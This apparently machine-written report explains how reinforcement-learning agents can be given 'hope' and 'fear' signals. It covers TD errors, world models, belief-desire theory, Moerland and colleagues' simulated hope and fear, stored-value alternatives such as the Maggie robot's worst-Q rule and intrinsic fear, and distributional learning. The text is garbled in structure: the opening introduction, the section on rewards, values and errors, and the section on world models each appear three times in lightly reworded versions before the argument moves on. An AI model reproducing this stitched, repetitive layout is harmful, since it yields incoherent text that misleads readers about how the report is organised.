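# Hope and Fear from Simulated Futures in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning

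## What do hope and fear mean for an agent that learns from reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Some of these agents also learn a model of their surroundings and use it to simulate what might happen next. In 2016 Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, computer scientists at Delft University of Technology, proposed in *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an artificial agent's hope and fear should come from these simulations. They weighted each simulated future by its probability and took hope from the best of them and fear from the worst. Earlier work had derived both from a single number, the agent's stored estimate of how good its present situation is.

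The proposal combines the mathematics of reward learning with the belief-desire theory of emotion from psychology. Neither requires much background, but the later arguments depend on exact definitions.

### Rewards, values and errors

At each time step, the agent is in some state s, such as a position in a building, and takes an action a. The environment then produces a reward r, a positive or negative number, and a next state s′. When the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, researchers call this a Markov decision process.

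The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less: at γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies two steps beyond the present one counts as 8.1. The state value V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent expects from state s onward:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The E stands for an average over all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Q(s,a) is the same quantity for taking action a in state s. An agent cannot choose an action from state values alone, as Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*. If it has Q-values, it can compare its options.

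An agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses actions. An agent with a greedy policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it never learns whether the other actions are better than estimated. Most learning agents therefore act partly at random, and the rule they actually follow is called their behavioural policy. An ε-greedy policy usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but, with a small probability ε, picks any action at random. A softmax (or Boltzmann) policy gives actions with higher Q-values a higher probability. Murphy compares the two policies when there are two actions to choose from. With estimates of 4.9 and 5.1, an ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.1 takes the worse action 5% of the time and a softmax policy takes it 45% of the time. With estimates of 1 and 9, the ε-greedy figure is still 5%, while the softmax figure falls to practically zero.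 An ε-greedy agent is therefore as likely to make a disastrous random move as a harmless one, which will matter once fear depends on what the agent is likely to do.

Agents learn values by correcting them. The correction uses the temporal-difference (TD) error, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than the stored value predicted:

TD error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a delivery robot has stored a value of 5 for a hallway and 4 for the landing beyond it, with γ = 0.9. It moves from the hallway to the landing and receives a reward of −1 for the battery power it used. The TD error is −1 + 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −2.4, so the move went worse than predicted. The robot then adds a fraction of this error, set by the learning rate, to the hallway's value. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new value is 5 − 0.24 = 4.76. The same correction works for Q-values. In the Delft group's version,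 V(s) is the highest Q-value in s, so the value of the next state is the Q-value of the best action available there.

After enough repetitions the values settle, but when outcomes are random, TD errors still occur and average out to zero. For example, the robot's last step might be to enter a lift that works 80% of the time, for a reward of 10, and jams 20% of the time, for a reward of −5. The task ends either way. The settled value of entering is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, so each success produces a TD error of +3 and each jam produces one of −12, however long the robot has been doing the job.

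### With and without a world model

An agent can do everything described so far without knowing how the environment works. A model-free agent adjusts its stored values (also called cached values) from experience and looks them up, without any simulation, when it has to act. This method is simple, but Murphy notes that model-free agents may need a great many interactions with the environment before they find a good policy, which is a problem when real interactions are expensive.

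A model-based agent also learns a world model, an estimate of which states and rewards follow from which actions. In small problems, simple counts and averages can be enough. The 2016 agent of Moerland and colleagues counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, turns the counts into probabilities, and averages the rewards it received. If the robot has entered the lift 50 times and the lift jammed 10 times, the model gives a jam a probability of 0.2.

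An agent with a world model can run a rollout, a simulation of one possible future. It starts from some state, picks an action, draws a next state from the model's probabilities, records the predicted reward, and repeats from the new state. The term comes from computer backgammon, where programs evaluated a position by playing it out many times with random dice.

Agents can use their models between decisions or when making one. In background planning, simulation serves as extra practice. The classic example is Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton published in 1991. Between real steps, a Dyna agent picks state-action pairs it has met before, uses the model to predict what would follow, and updates its Q-values as though the event had really happened. To choose an action, it looks up those values. In decision-time planning, the agent runs rollouts from its current state before acting.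 *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (2022) describes these as the two prevalent styles of model-based planning, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the game-playing program MuZero and the agent PlaNet as notable examples of the decision-time style.

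## What do hope and fear mean for an agent that learns from reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Some agents also learn a model of their surroundings and use it to simulate what might happen next. *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2016) proposes deriving an agent's hope and fear from these simulations. The method weights simulated futures by their probability, then derives hope from the best and fear from the worst. Earlier work had derived both from a single number, the agent's stored estimate of how good its present situation is.

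The proposal combines the mathematics of reward learning with psychology's belief-desire theory of emotion. Neither needs much background, but the later arguments depend on exact definitions.

### Rewards, values and errors

At each time step, the agent is in some state s (such as a position in a building) and takes an action a. The environment then returns a reward r, a positive or negative number, and a next state s′. When the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, researchers call this a Markov decision process.

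The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less: at γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies two steps beyond the present one counts as 8.1. The state value V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent expects from state s onward:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The E stands for an average over all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Q(s,a) is the same quantity for taking action a in state s. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that it is not clear how to choose an action from state values alone. An agent with Q-values can compare its possible actions directly.

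An agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses actions. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it may never find out that another action is better than it looks. Many learning agents therefore act partly at random, and the rule they actually follow, including the randomness, is their behavioural policy. An ε-greedy policy takes the best-looking action most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks any action at random. A softmax (or Boltzmann) policy makes an action more likely the better it looks. In Murphy's example of a choice between two actions with estimates of 4.9 and 5.1, an ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.1 takes the worse action 5% of the time and a softmax policy takes it 45% of the time. With estimates of 1 and 9, the ε-greedy policy still takes the worse action 5% of the time, but the softmax policy almost never does. So when an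 ε-greedy agent explores, it is as likely to pick a disastrous action as a harmless one, which matters a good deal when fear depends on what the agent is likely to do.

Agents learn values by correcting them. The correction uses the temporal-difference (TD) error, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than the stored value predicted:

TD error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a delivery robot has stored a value of 5 for a hallway and 4 for the landing beyond it, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. It moves from the hallway to the landing and receives a reward of −1 for the battery power it used. The TD error is −1 + 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −2.4, so the move went worse than the stored value predicted. The robot adds a fraction of this error, set by the learning rate, to the hallway's value. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new value is 5 − 0.24 = 4.76. The same correction works for Q-values.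 The Delft group defines the value of a state as the Q-value of the best action available there.

After enough repetitions the values settle. If outcomes are partly random, the TD errors then average zero, but individual errors persist. Suppose the robot's last step is to enter a lift, which works 80% of the time, for a reward of 10, and jams 20% of the time, for a reward of −5. The task ends either way. The settled value of entering is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, so each success brings a TD error of +3 and each jam one of −12, however long the robot has been doing the job.

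### With and without a world model

Everything so far is possible without any knowledge of how the environment works. A model-free agent adjusts its stored values (also called cached values) from experience and, when it has to act, looks them up without simulating anything. The method is simple, but Murphy notes that such agents may need a great many interactions with the environment before they find a good policy.

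A model-based agent also learns a world model, an estimate of which states and rewards follow from which actions. In small problems, it can build this model from counts and averages. The 2016 agent of Moerland and colleagues counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, turns the counts into probabilities, and averages the rewards it received. If the robot has entered the lift 50 times and the lift jammed 10 times, the estimated probability of a jam is 0.2.

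An agent with a world model can run a rollout, which simulates one possible future step by step. Starting from some state, the agent picks an action, draws a next state from the model's probabilities, records the predicted reward, and repeats. The term comes from backgammon, where programs evaluated a position by playing it out many times with random dice.

Agents use their models at two different times. In background planning, simulation serves as extra practice. The classic example is Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton published in 1991. Between real steps, a Dyna agent picks state-action pairs it has met before, uses the model to compute what would follow, and updates its Q-values as though this had really happened. It looks up these values when it needs to act. In decision-time planning, the agent runs rollouts from its current state before acting. *Brain-Inspired Planning for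 Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the game-playing program MuZero and the agent PlaNet as notable examples. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (2022) treats these as the two prevalent styles of planning with a model.

The difference matters for hope and fear because a Dyna agent, though it simulates futures, uses only numbers when it acts and considers no particular future that it could be hopeful or afraid about. The boundary with model-free learning is also not entirely clear. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies planning that emerges in agents whose designers gave them no explicit world model.

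The 2016 agent uses its model both before and after each action. Before acting, it runs a batch of rollouts from its current state, which supply the emotion signals. It then acts, updates its counts, and works backward from the state it has just left, correcting the values of earlier states that lead there. Without this last step, a rollout might produce a large TD error merely because a stored value was out of date, and the agent would register fear of something its values should already reflect. The agent chooses its actions from stored Q-values, not from the rollouts, so in these experiments hope and fear are measured but do not affect its behavior.

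### Belief, desire and the strength of an emotion

The psychological half of the proposal comes from Rainer Reisenzein of the University of Greifswald, whose *Emotional Experience in the Computational Belief–Desire Theory of Emotion* (2009) explains emotions as products of what a person believes and wants. In his running example, Mary wants a Mr Schroiber to become chancellor. If she becomes certain that he has won, she is happy. If she thinks he may win but is not sure, she hopes. Had she wanted him to lose, the first belief would have made her unhappy and the second would have made her afraid.

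The quantitative version uses two numbers for any state of affairs p. Belief, b(p), runs from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Desire, d(p), is positive for what a person wants, negative for what they want to avoid, and zero for what leaves them indifferent. Happiness and unhappiness require b = 1, while hope and fear require b strictly between 0 and 1. The intensity of hope or fear rises with the magnitude of the product b × d. Reisenzein (2009), in *Emotions as metarepresentational states of mind*, leaves the exact function open and treats the product as the default. Under that default, a 1% chance of something with a desire of −1,000 is as frightening as a 50% chance of something with a desire of −20.

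The evidence for the product rule is limited. Reisenzein reports an experiment that he ran with Junge in 2006, in which people won or lost money in lotteries with varying stakes and odds and rated their surprise, disappointment and relief. The results supported the theory's predictions even for individual participants. But people feel these emotions once the outcome is known, and the experiment did not measure hope and fear. By Reisenzein's own account, studies of this kind were still few.

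The theory is attractive to engineers because it requires very little. Rival theories derive emotions from many judgements, such as those about novelty, blame and one's power to cope. Reisenzein argues that his own may be easier to compute because most of that complexity moves into the content of beliefs and desires, so the mechanism that produces the emotion can stay simple. A model-based agent already has probabilities and values, which are natural candidates for beliefs and desires.

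### From the theory to the agent

Moerland and colleagues make two substitutions. Belief becomes the probability of reaching a state, and desire becomes the TD error of getting there.

| Emotion | Belief | Desire | Counterpart in the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | certain | positive | positive TD error now |
| Distress | certain | negative | negative TD error now |
| Hope | uncertain | positive | positive TD error, anticipated |
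| Fear | uncertain | negative | negative TD error, anticipated |

An agent can be certain only of the transition it has just experienced, so b = 1 for that transition and the intensity is the TD error. The robot's joy is 3 when the lift works, and its distress is 12 when the lift jams. Both signals persist after learning has finished because the outcome is still random.

The group argues against using the reward itself as the measure of desire because its zero point is arbitrary. Many designers give an agent a small penalty at every step, and if reward measured desire, such an agent would be in distress even while making excellent progress. The TD error largely avoids this problem. If we add 1 to every reward in a task that never ends, with γ = 0.9, every value rises by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the TD error changes by 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. The cancellation is exact only for tasks without an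 end. When what happens in a task affects how soon it ends, as in all three of the group's test problems, adding a constant also changes how attractive it is to finish, and some TD errors shift.

The group presents joy as TD error as following directly from belief-desire theory. It seems to me a looser fit than that.

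## What do hope and fear mean for an agent that learns from reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Some of these agents also learn a model of their surroundings and use it to simulate what might happen next. In *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Moerland, Broekens and Jonker proposed that an agent's hope and fear should come from such simulations. They weighted simulated futures by their probability and derived hope from the best of them and fear from the worst. Earlier work had derived both from a single number, the agent's stored estimate of how good its present situation is.

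The proposal combines the mathematics of reward learning with the belief-desire theory of emotion from psychology. Neither needs much background, but the later arguments depend on exact definitions.

### Rewards, values and errors

At each time step, the agent is in some state s (such as a position in a building) and takes an action a. The environment then returns a reward r, a positive or negative number, and the next state s′. If the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process.

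The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less: at γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies two steps beyond the present one counts as 8.1. The state value V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent expects from state s onward:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E is the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Q(s,a) is the same quantity for taking action a in state s. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that it is not clear how to choose an action from state values alone. An agent with Q-values can compare its options directly.

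An agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, written π. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it may never find out that another action is better than it looks. Many learning agents therefore act partly at random, and the policy they actually follow, including this randomness, is called their behavioural policy. An ε-greedy policy takes the best-looking action most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks any action at random. A softmax (or Boltzmann) policy makes an action more likely the better it looks. Murphy compares the two on a choice between two actions. When the estimated Q-values are 4.9 and 5.1, an ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.1 takes the worse action 5% of the time, and a softmax policy takes it 45% of the time. When the estimates are 1 and 9, the ε-greedy policy still takes the worse action 5% of the time, but the softmax policy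 practically never does. An ε-greedy agent that is exploring is therefore as likely to pick a disastrous action as a harmless one, which matters a good deal when fear depends on what the agent is likely to do.

Agents learn values by correcting them. The correction uses the temporal-difference (TD) error, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than the stored value predicted:

TD error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

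Suppose a delivery robot has stored a value of 5 for a hallway and 4 for the landing beyond it, with γ = 0.9. It rolls from the hallway to the landing and receives a reward of −1 for the battery it used. The TD error is −1 + 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −2.4, so the move went worse than the stored value predicted. The robot adds a fraction of this error to the hallway's value. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new value is 5 − 0.24 = 4.76. The same correction works for Q-values. The Delft group takes the value of a state to be the Q-value of the best action available there.

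After enough repetitions the values settle, but if outcomes are partly random, TD errors continue and average out to zero. Suppose the robot's last step is to enter a lift that works 80% of the time, for a reward of 10, and jams 20% of the time, for a reward of −5. The task ends either way. The value of entering settles at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. From then on, each success brings a TD error of +3 and each jam one of −12.

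### With and without a world model

An agent can do everything described so far without knowing how the environment works. A model-free agent adjusts its values from experience and, when it has to act, looks them up without simulating anything. These are called stored values, or cached values. The method is simple, but Murphy notes that such agents may need a great many interactions with the environment before they find a good policy.

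A model-based agent also learns a world model, an estimate of which states and rewards follow from which actions. In small problems, it can do this with simple counts and averages. Moerland and colleagues' 2016 agent counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, turns the counts into probabilities, and averages the rewards it received. If the lift jammed 10 of the 50 times the robot entered it, the estimated probability of a jam is 0.2.

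An agent with a world model can run a rollout, which is a simulation of one future, step by step. Starting from some state, the agent picks an action, draws a next state from the model's probabilities, records the predicted reward, and repeats. The term comes from backgammon, where programs evaluated a position by playing it out many times with random dice.

Agents can use their models at two different times. In background planning, simulation serves as extra practice. The classic example is Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1991. Between real steps, a Dyna agent picks state-action pairs it has met before, uses the model to compute what would follow, and updates its Q-values as though the event had really happened. When it needs to act, it looks up the updated values. In decision-time planning, the agent runs rollouts from its current state before acting. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time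 vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (2022) treats these as the two prevalent styles of planning with a model. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the game-playing program MuZero and the agent PlaNet as notable examples of decision-time planning.

The difference matters for hope and fear because a Dyna agent uses simulated experience to learn values but acts on those values alone, so it has no particular future in view to be hopeful or afraid about. The boundary with model-free learning is also not sharp, since *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies planning that emerges in model-free agents.

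The 2016 agent uses its model both before and after each action. Before acting, it runs a batch of rollouts from its current state, and these supply the emotion signals. After acting, it updates its counts and works backward from the state it has just left, correcting the values of earlier states that lead there. Without this correction, a rollout might produce a large TD error merely because a stored value was out of date, and the agent would register fear of something its values should already reflect. The agent chooses actions from stored Q-values rather than from the rollouts, so hope and fear do not influence its behavior in these experiments.

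### Belief, desire and the strength of an emotion

The psychological half of the proposal comes from Rainer Reisenzein's *Emotional Experience in the Computational Belief–Desire Theory of Emotion* (2009), which explains emotions as products of what a person believes and wants. In his running example, Mary wants a Mr Schroiber to become chancellor. She is happy if she becomes certain that he has won, and she hopes if she thinks he may win. If she wanted him to lose, the same two beliefs would make her unhappy and afraid, respectively.

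The quantitative version assigns two numbers to any state of affairs p. Belief, b(p), runs from 0 (certain that p is false) to 1 (certain that p is true). Desire, d(p), is positive if a person wants p, negative if they want to avoid it, and zero if they are indifferent. Happiness and unhappiness require b = 1, while hope and fear require b strictly between 0 and 1. The intensity of hope or fear rises with the size of the product b × d. Reisenzein (2009), in *Emotions as metarepresentational states of mind*, leaves the exact function open and treats the plain product as the default. Under that default, a 1% chance of something with a desire of −1,000 is as frightening as a 50% chance of something with a desire of −20.

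The evidence for the product rule is encouraging but indirect. Reisenzein reports a 2006 experiment with Junge in which people won or lost money in lotteries with varying stakes and odds and rated their reactions. The results supported the theory's predictions even for individual participants. But the participants rated surprise, disappointment and relief, which people feel once they know the outcome, rather than hope or fear. Reisenzein also notes that there were still few studies of this kind.

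The theory appeals to engineers because it requires very little. Rival theories derive emotions from many judgements, such as those about novelty, blame and one's power to cope. Reisenzein argues that his own may be easier to compute because it moves most of that complexity into the content of beliefs and desires, so the mechanism that produces the emotion can stay simple. A model-based agent already has probabilities and values, which are natural candidates for beliefs and desires.

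### From the theory to the agent

Moerland and colleagues make two substitutions. Belief becomes the probability of reaching a state, and desire becomes the TD error of getting there.

| Emotion | Belief | Desire | Counterpart in the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | certain | positive | positive TD error now |
| Distress | certain | negative | negative TD error now |
| Hope | uncertain | positive | positive TD error, anticipated |
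| Fear | uncertain | negative | negative TD error, anticipated |

An agent can be certain only of the transition it has just made, so b = 1 for that transition and the intensity is the size of the TD error. The robot registers a joy of 3 when the lift works and a distress of 12 when it jams. Both signals persist after learning has finished because the outcome still depends on chance.

The group rejects the reward itself, a seemingly simpler measure of desire, because it depends on an arbitrary zero point. Many designers give an agent a small penalty for every step, and on a reward-based definition such an agent would be in distress even while making excellent progress. The TD error largely avoids this problem. Adding 1 to every reward in a task that never ends, with γ = 0.9, raises every value by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the TD error changes by 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. In tasks that end sooner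 or later depending on what happens, the cancellation is not exact, because adding a constant also changes how attractive it is to finish. All three of the group's test problems are of this kind.

Joy as a positive TD error fits belief-desire theory only loosely, though the group presents it as following directly from the theory. Suppose Mary is 99% sure of a victory that she values at 10. When the news confirms it, Reisenzein's formula gives a happiness of 10, since happiness there depends on desire alone. The TD error gives 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, because her expectations had already counted the win. The translation makes desire relative to expectation. This is a choice, though it has some support. Reisenzein himself cites a brain-imaging study in which activity in regions linked to emotion followed the gap between expected and actual winnings. The same choice applies to hope and fear, so an agent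 has no hope of a good outcome that it fully expects.

Hope and fear are the same TD errors, computed over simulated futures. The agent multiplies the probability of each future state by the TD error of reaching it. Simulated fear, F(s), is the most negative of these products, and simulated hope, H(s), is the most positive. Just before the robot enters the lift, the product for the possible jam is 0.2 × −12 = −2.4. F(s) is negative, and a larger magnitude means stronger fear. The probability depends on the agent's own likely choices as well as chance events in the world, so two agents with the same world model but different behavioural policies can fear different things.

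In *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, Broekens (2018) later extended the idea to people and animals, using an example from his own family. His six-year-old son is unafraid both when climbing rocks and when standing at the edge of a ravine. At the ravine, the boy's mother is frightened even though she has a firm hold on him. Broekens considers the rocks more dangerous. In his account, the mother is afraid because she can imagine the fall and the boy does not. The anecdote isn't proof, but it illustrates how this kind of fear depends on what an agent simulates, which may not match the danger it is in.

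"Hope" and "fear" are therefore names for computed signals. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, stress that an agent does not learn its emotions; the designer derives them from quantities such as the agent's values and model. Broekens says that he uses the two words "loosely". The 2016 agent also implements only part of Reisenzein's theory, in which an emotion signal draws attention to its cause and, when strong enough, produces a conscious feeling. The agent does neither. This report considers whether the agent's signals deserve their names after reviewing the evidence on how they behave.

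## What do stored values capture of hope and fear, and what do they miss?

An agent can signal hope or fear without simulating anything if it has already stored a suitable number for its current state, such as the state value, V(s). *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning* (Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker, 2014) sets hope and fear equal to V(s). A positive value is hope, a negative value is fear, and the size of the value is the strength of the emotion. The group's journal article, *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear* (2015), argues that both emotions anticipate gain or loss, which a learned value predicts.

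Broekens and Jonker then co-wrote the 2016 proposal with Moerland, in which they argue that anticipation requires a model and forward simulation. So the disagreement is partly about whether anticipation means having a prediction or working through what might happen.

### Hope and fear as a state value

Jacobs and colleagues sensibly judged such labels by how closely a signal's rises and falls match those of the emotion in people and animals. They had an agent collect rewards in a maze and compared its signals with findings from psychology. Infants show distress and pleasure in their first months, joy at about three months and fear usually at seven or eight months. In the agent, too, joy and distress appeared before hope and fear. Joy weakened when the agent kept receiving the same reward. Fear showed extinction, the fading that psychologists observe when a warning sign no longer leads to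 harm. More randomness in the task made joy and distress more intense. They could not confirm the prediction that lower expectations would reduce hope and intensify the reaction to the outcome.

Some of these successes were close to guaranteed. If V(s) starts at zero, only TD errors can change it, so joy and distress must come before hope and fear. Broekens and Baarslag (2014) acknowledge in *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference Error* that this order holds by definition. The effect of randomness also follows partly from the definition of joy, which in this version is the TD error multiplied by 1 − P, where P is the probability of the transition that occurred. Randomness makes each transition less probable, which increases the multiplier.

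Stored values can reproduce extinction, in which a learned fear fades once the punishment stops. Suppose a state led to a punishment of −10 on an agent's first 10 visits and to nothing on the next 90. If the agent computes values from counted outcomes, V(s) climbs from −10 to −1. The agent still has the punishments on record, but they make up a smaller share of the outcomes, which fits the view that extinction adds new learning without erasing the old. If the agent kept only a running average, V(s) would also rise, but the agent would have no record of the individual punishments.

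Counting outcomes in this way requires a simple world model, so a stored value is not always model-free. A value is "stored" if the agent looks up a number it has already computed when it arrives in the state.

### When good and bad futures cancel

The main weakness of V(s) as a measure of fear is that it is an average. If a jam gave the delivery robot in front of its lift a reward of −40 instead of −5, the value of entering would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. By this measure, the robot would have neither hope nor fear, just as in an empty corridor where nothing happens.

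In the same year as the original proposal, Broekens and Baarslag acknowledged that people can be hopeful and afraid in the same situation, so they split the value in two, with V₊(s) for the positive paths from a state and V₋(s) for the negative ones. They tested the split on simulated gamblers, which chose between a sure reward of 0.2 and a gamble with a 90% chance of losing 0.2 and a 10% chance of winning 0.8, for an average of −0.1. Some agents valued each state by its best possible outcome, as though they controlled the odds. These agents came to prefer the gamble, and their fear, measured by V₋, grew as they kept losing. If fear required a negative V(s), they would have shown none, because they estimated the gamble's value as positive. Broekens and Baarslag point out that evidence on whether problem gamblers feel fear before a likely loss could help decide between the two definitions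 of fear.

### Keeping harm on a separate record

A robotics group at Carlos III University of Madrid met the same problem in behaviour. Malfaz and Salichs (2011), in *Learning to avoid risky actions*, observed that a standard Q-learning agent does not learn to avoid actions that harm it only once in a while, such as parachuting, because their average result can be positive. Salichs and Malfaz (2012) therefore gave their agent a second stored number, the worst Q-value so far:

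Q_worst(s,a) ← min[Q_worst(s,a), r + γ max Q_worst(s′,a′)]

After each step, the agent compares the old worst value with what has just happened and keeps the lower one. The max runs over the next actions a′, so the agent assumes it will next take the least harmful one. Fear starts when the worst value of doing nothing falls below a fixed threshold. The researchers chose doing nothing because they could then attribute any harm to somebody else. They tested the rule on software characters in a text-based game, where another character might greet the agent, rob it or kick it.

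Castro-González, Malfaz and Salichs (2013), in *An autonomous social robot in fear*, applied the rule to Maggie, a wheeled robot with touch sensors. Two people took turns approaching Maggie during a learning phase of about 700 actions, which lasted more than seven hours. Perico was always kind, while Alvaro was usually kind but hit or insulted the robot in 5 of 37 interactions. The ordinary Q-value of interacting with Alvaro stayed high, so a signal based on the average would have indicated hope. The worst value crossed the threshold of −10 at the 182nd action, and from then on Alvaro's presence triggered fear. Maggie learned two reactions that nobody had programmed. In this session it learned to drive off to its charging station or to the music player, and in another, where Alvaro chased it until he got bored, it learned to keep still.

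This clearly shows that a stored number can capture a danger that the average hides. But a minimum can never rise, so Maggie would stay afraid of Alvaro permanently even if he reformed, and the rule does not reproduce the extinction that V(s) does. The rule also ignores probability once the value has crossed the threshold, because Maggie's fear then jumps to one fixed level however rare the harm is. Castro-González and colleagues accept this, and compare her fear to that of people who are terrified of flying even though crashes are very rare.

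Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, were trying to solve a different problem. They worked with deep Q-networks (DQNs), in which a neural network estimates the Q-values. As such an agent improves, it stops having accidents, its recent training data no longer contain any, and the network forgets what it had learned about them. Then the accidents start again. The remedy is a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps. After each catastrophe, the agent files the last k states as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe, and it keeps the dangerous ones permanently. The second network trains on equal numbers of both, so its output probably overstates rare dangers. The agent then learns its Q-values from a reduced target:

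target = r + max Q(s′,a′) − λ × danger(s′)

Here danger(s′) is the second network's output, and λ is its weight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, using a perfect danger estimate lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε.

In a toy problem, the player earns more the higher it stands on a hill, but dies if it steps over the edge. Ordinary DQNs kept dying periodically, while every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Intrinsic fear also raised scores on all three Atari games tested, but in Seaquest agents lost lives about as often as they did without it. Replaying catastrophes more often, without a danger estimate, did not help in the toy problems. The warning also has to come early enough for the agent to recover. In the unsuccessful runs of a pole-balancing task, the network signalled danger only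 in the last five moves, which was too late.

Lipton and colleagues' agents must have accidents before they can learn to avoid them. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the fear in advance. Their agent had to reach a goal in a simulated street scene where one wrong move ends the episode without any penalty, so ordinary rewards carry no information about the danger. They trained a memory network on 38 short sequences that approach the fatal spot and 38 harmless ones. While the agent learns, the network compares the agent's last three views with these sequences and imposes a penalty when their resemblance to the dangerous ones exceeds a threshold.

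| Agent | Average episode length (maximum 150 steps) | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115.1 | 0 |
| Fear from single images | 60.8 | 0.000 |
| Fear from sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 0.001 |
| Fear from sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 0.000 |
| Fear from sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 0.001 |

At the two lower thresholds, the agents survived somewhat longer but almost never reached the goal. Sanchez and colleagues cite an earlier method that started from a known good policy and earned 0.769. The version that judged danger from single images did worse because it penalized the agent at every step, which made ending the episode early the best policy. The researchers also liken a low threshold to an anxiety disorder, in which people overgeneralize their fears. I would not put much weight on this analogy, because the middle threshold produced the longest episodes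 and its difference from the low threshold is within the reported variation.

### Afraid of what?

A low V(s) does not identify its cause. Suppose the robot's stored value for a landing is −5. The robot might be about to get stuck in a lift, fall down the stairs or run out of battery, and the value would be the same. A rollout keeps the sequence of events that led to the bad outcome. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker therefore say that an advantage of their 2016 models is that an agent can explain which anticipated event caused its hope or fear.

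Stored numbers can partly specify what an agent fears. Maggie stores a separate worst value for each person, so its fear is directed at Alvaro, but the number doesn't indicate whether it fears a blow or an insult. In the pole-balancing task, the pole can fall to either side and the cart can run off either edge of the screen, but Lipton and colleagues' network gives one probability for all four accidents. A designer could in principle train a separate network for each kind of accident, but would have to list them in advance. A rollout, by contrast, can combine familiar steps into a sequence that the agent has never experienced.

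V(s) also depends on the zero point of the rewards, which is arbitrary. In the earlier example of an endless task, where adding 1 to every reward raised every value by 10, a state worth −5 would become worth +5. Fear would turn into hope of the same strength, even though the best actions would stay the same. Moerland and colleagues note in their survey that value-based models of emotion are sensitive to such shifts, unlike those based on the TD error. The same objection applies to Maggie's fixed threshold of −10.

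### Average or spread, stored or simulated

An agent need not simulate to register hope and fear together, because a model-free agent can store more than an average. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns the whole probability distribution of its return, the total discounted reward from a state onward. Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos brought the idea into deep reinforcement learning in 2017 with an agent called C51, which assigns probabilities to 51 possible returns for each action.

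The robot learns a return distribution much as it learns ordinary values. In front of the lift with the −40 jam, its experience gives it a distribution with 80% at +10 and 20% at −40. Suppose the robot reaches the lift from the hallway, with a reward of −1 for the battery power used and γ = 0.9. To update the hallway, it multiplies each possible return at the lift by 0.9 and adds the reward of −1. The hallway's distribution becomes 80% at +8 and 20% at −37. The average is −1, which ordinary TD learning would also give, but the distribution shows both the likely success and the possible disaster without any simulation. The robot could also use it to compute conditional value at risk, the average outcome within the worst fraction of cases.

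Whether the agent keeps an average or a spread is a separate choice from whether it stores the result or simulates it when needed. The table shows all four combinations for the robot in front of the lift.

| | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored** | V(s), as in Jacobs and colleagues: 0, so neither hope nor fear | Distributional learning: 80% at +10, 20% at −40 |
| **Simulated** | Many rollouts averaged into one score, as in backgammon programs: about 0 | Simulated hope and fear, as in Moerland and colleagues: H = 0.8 × 10 = 8, F = 0.2 × −40 = −8 |

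V₊ and V₋, Maggie's worst value, and the danger estimate of Lipton and colleagues are all stored values. Each keeps part of the spread of outcomes that V(s) averages away.

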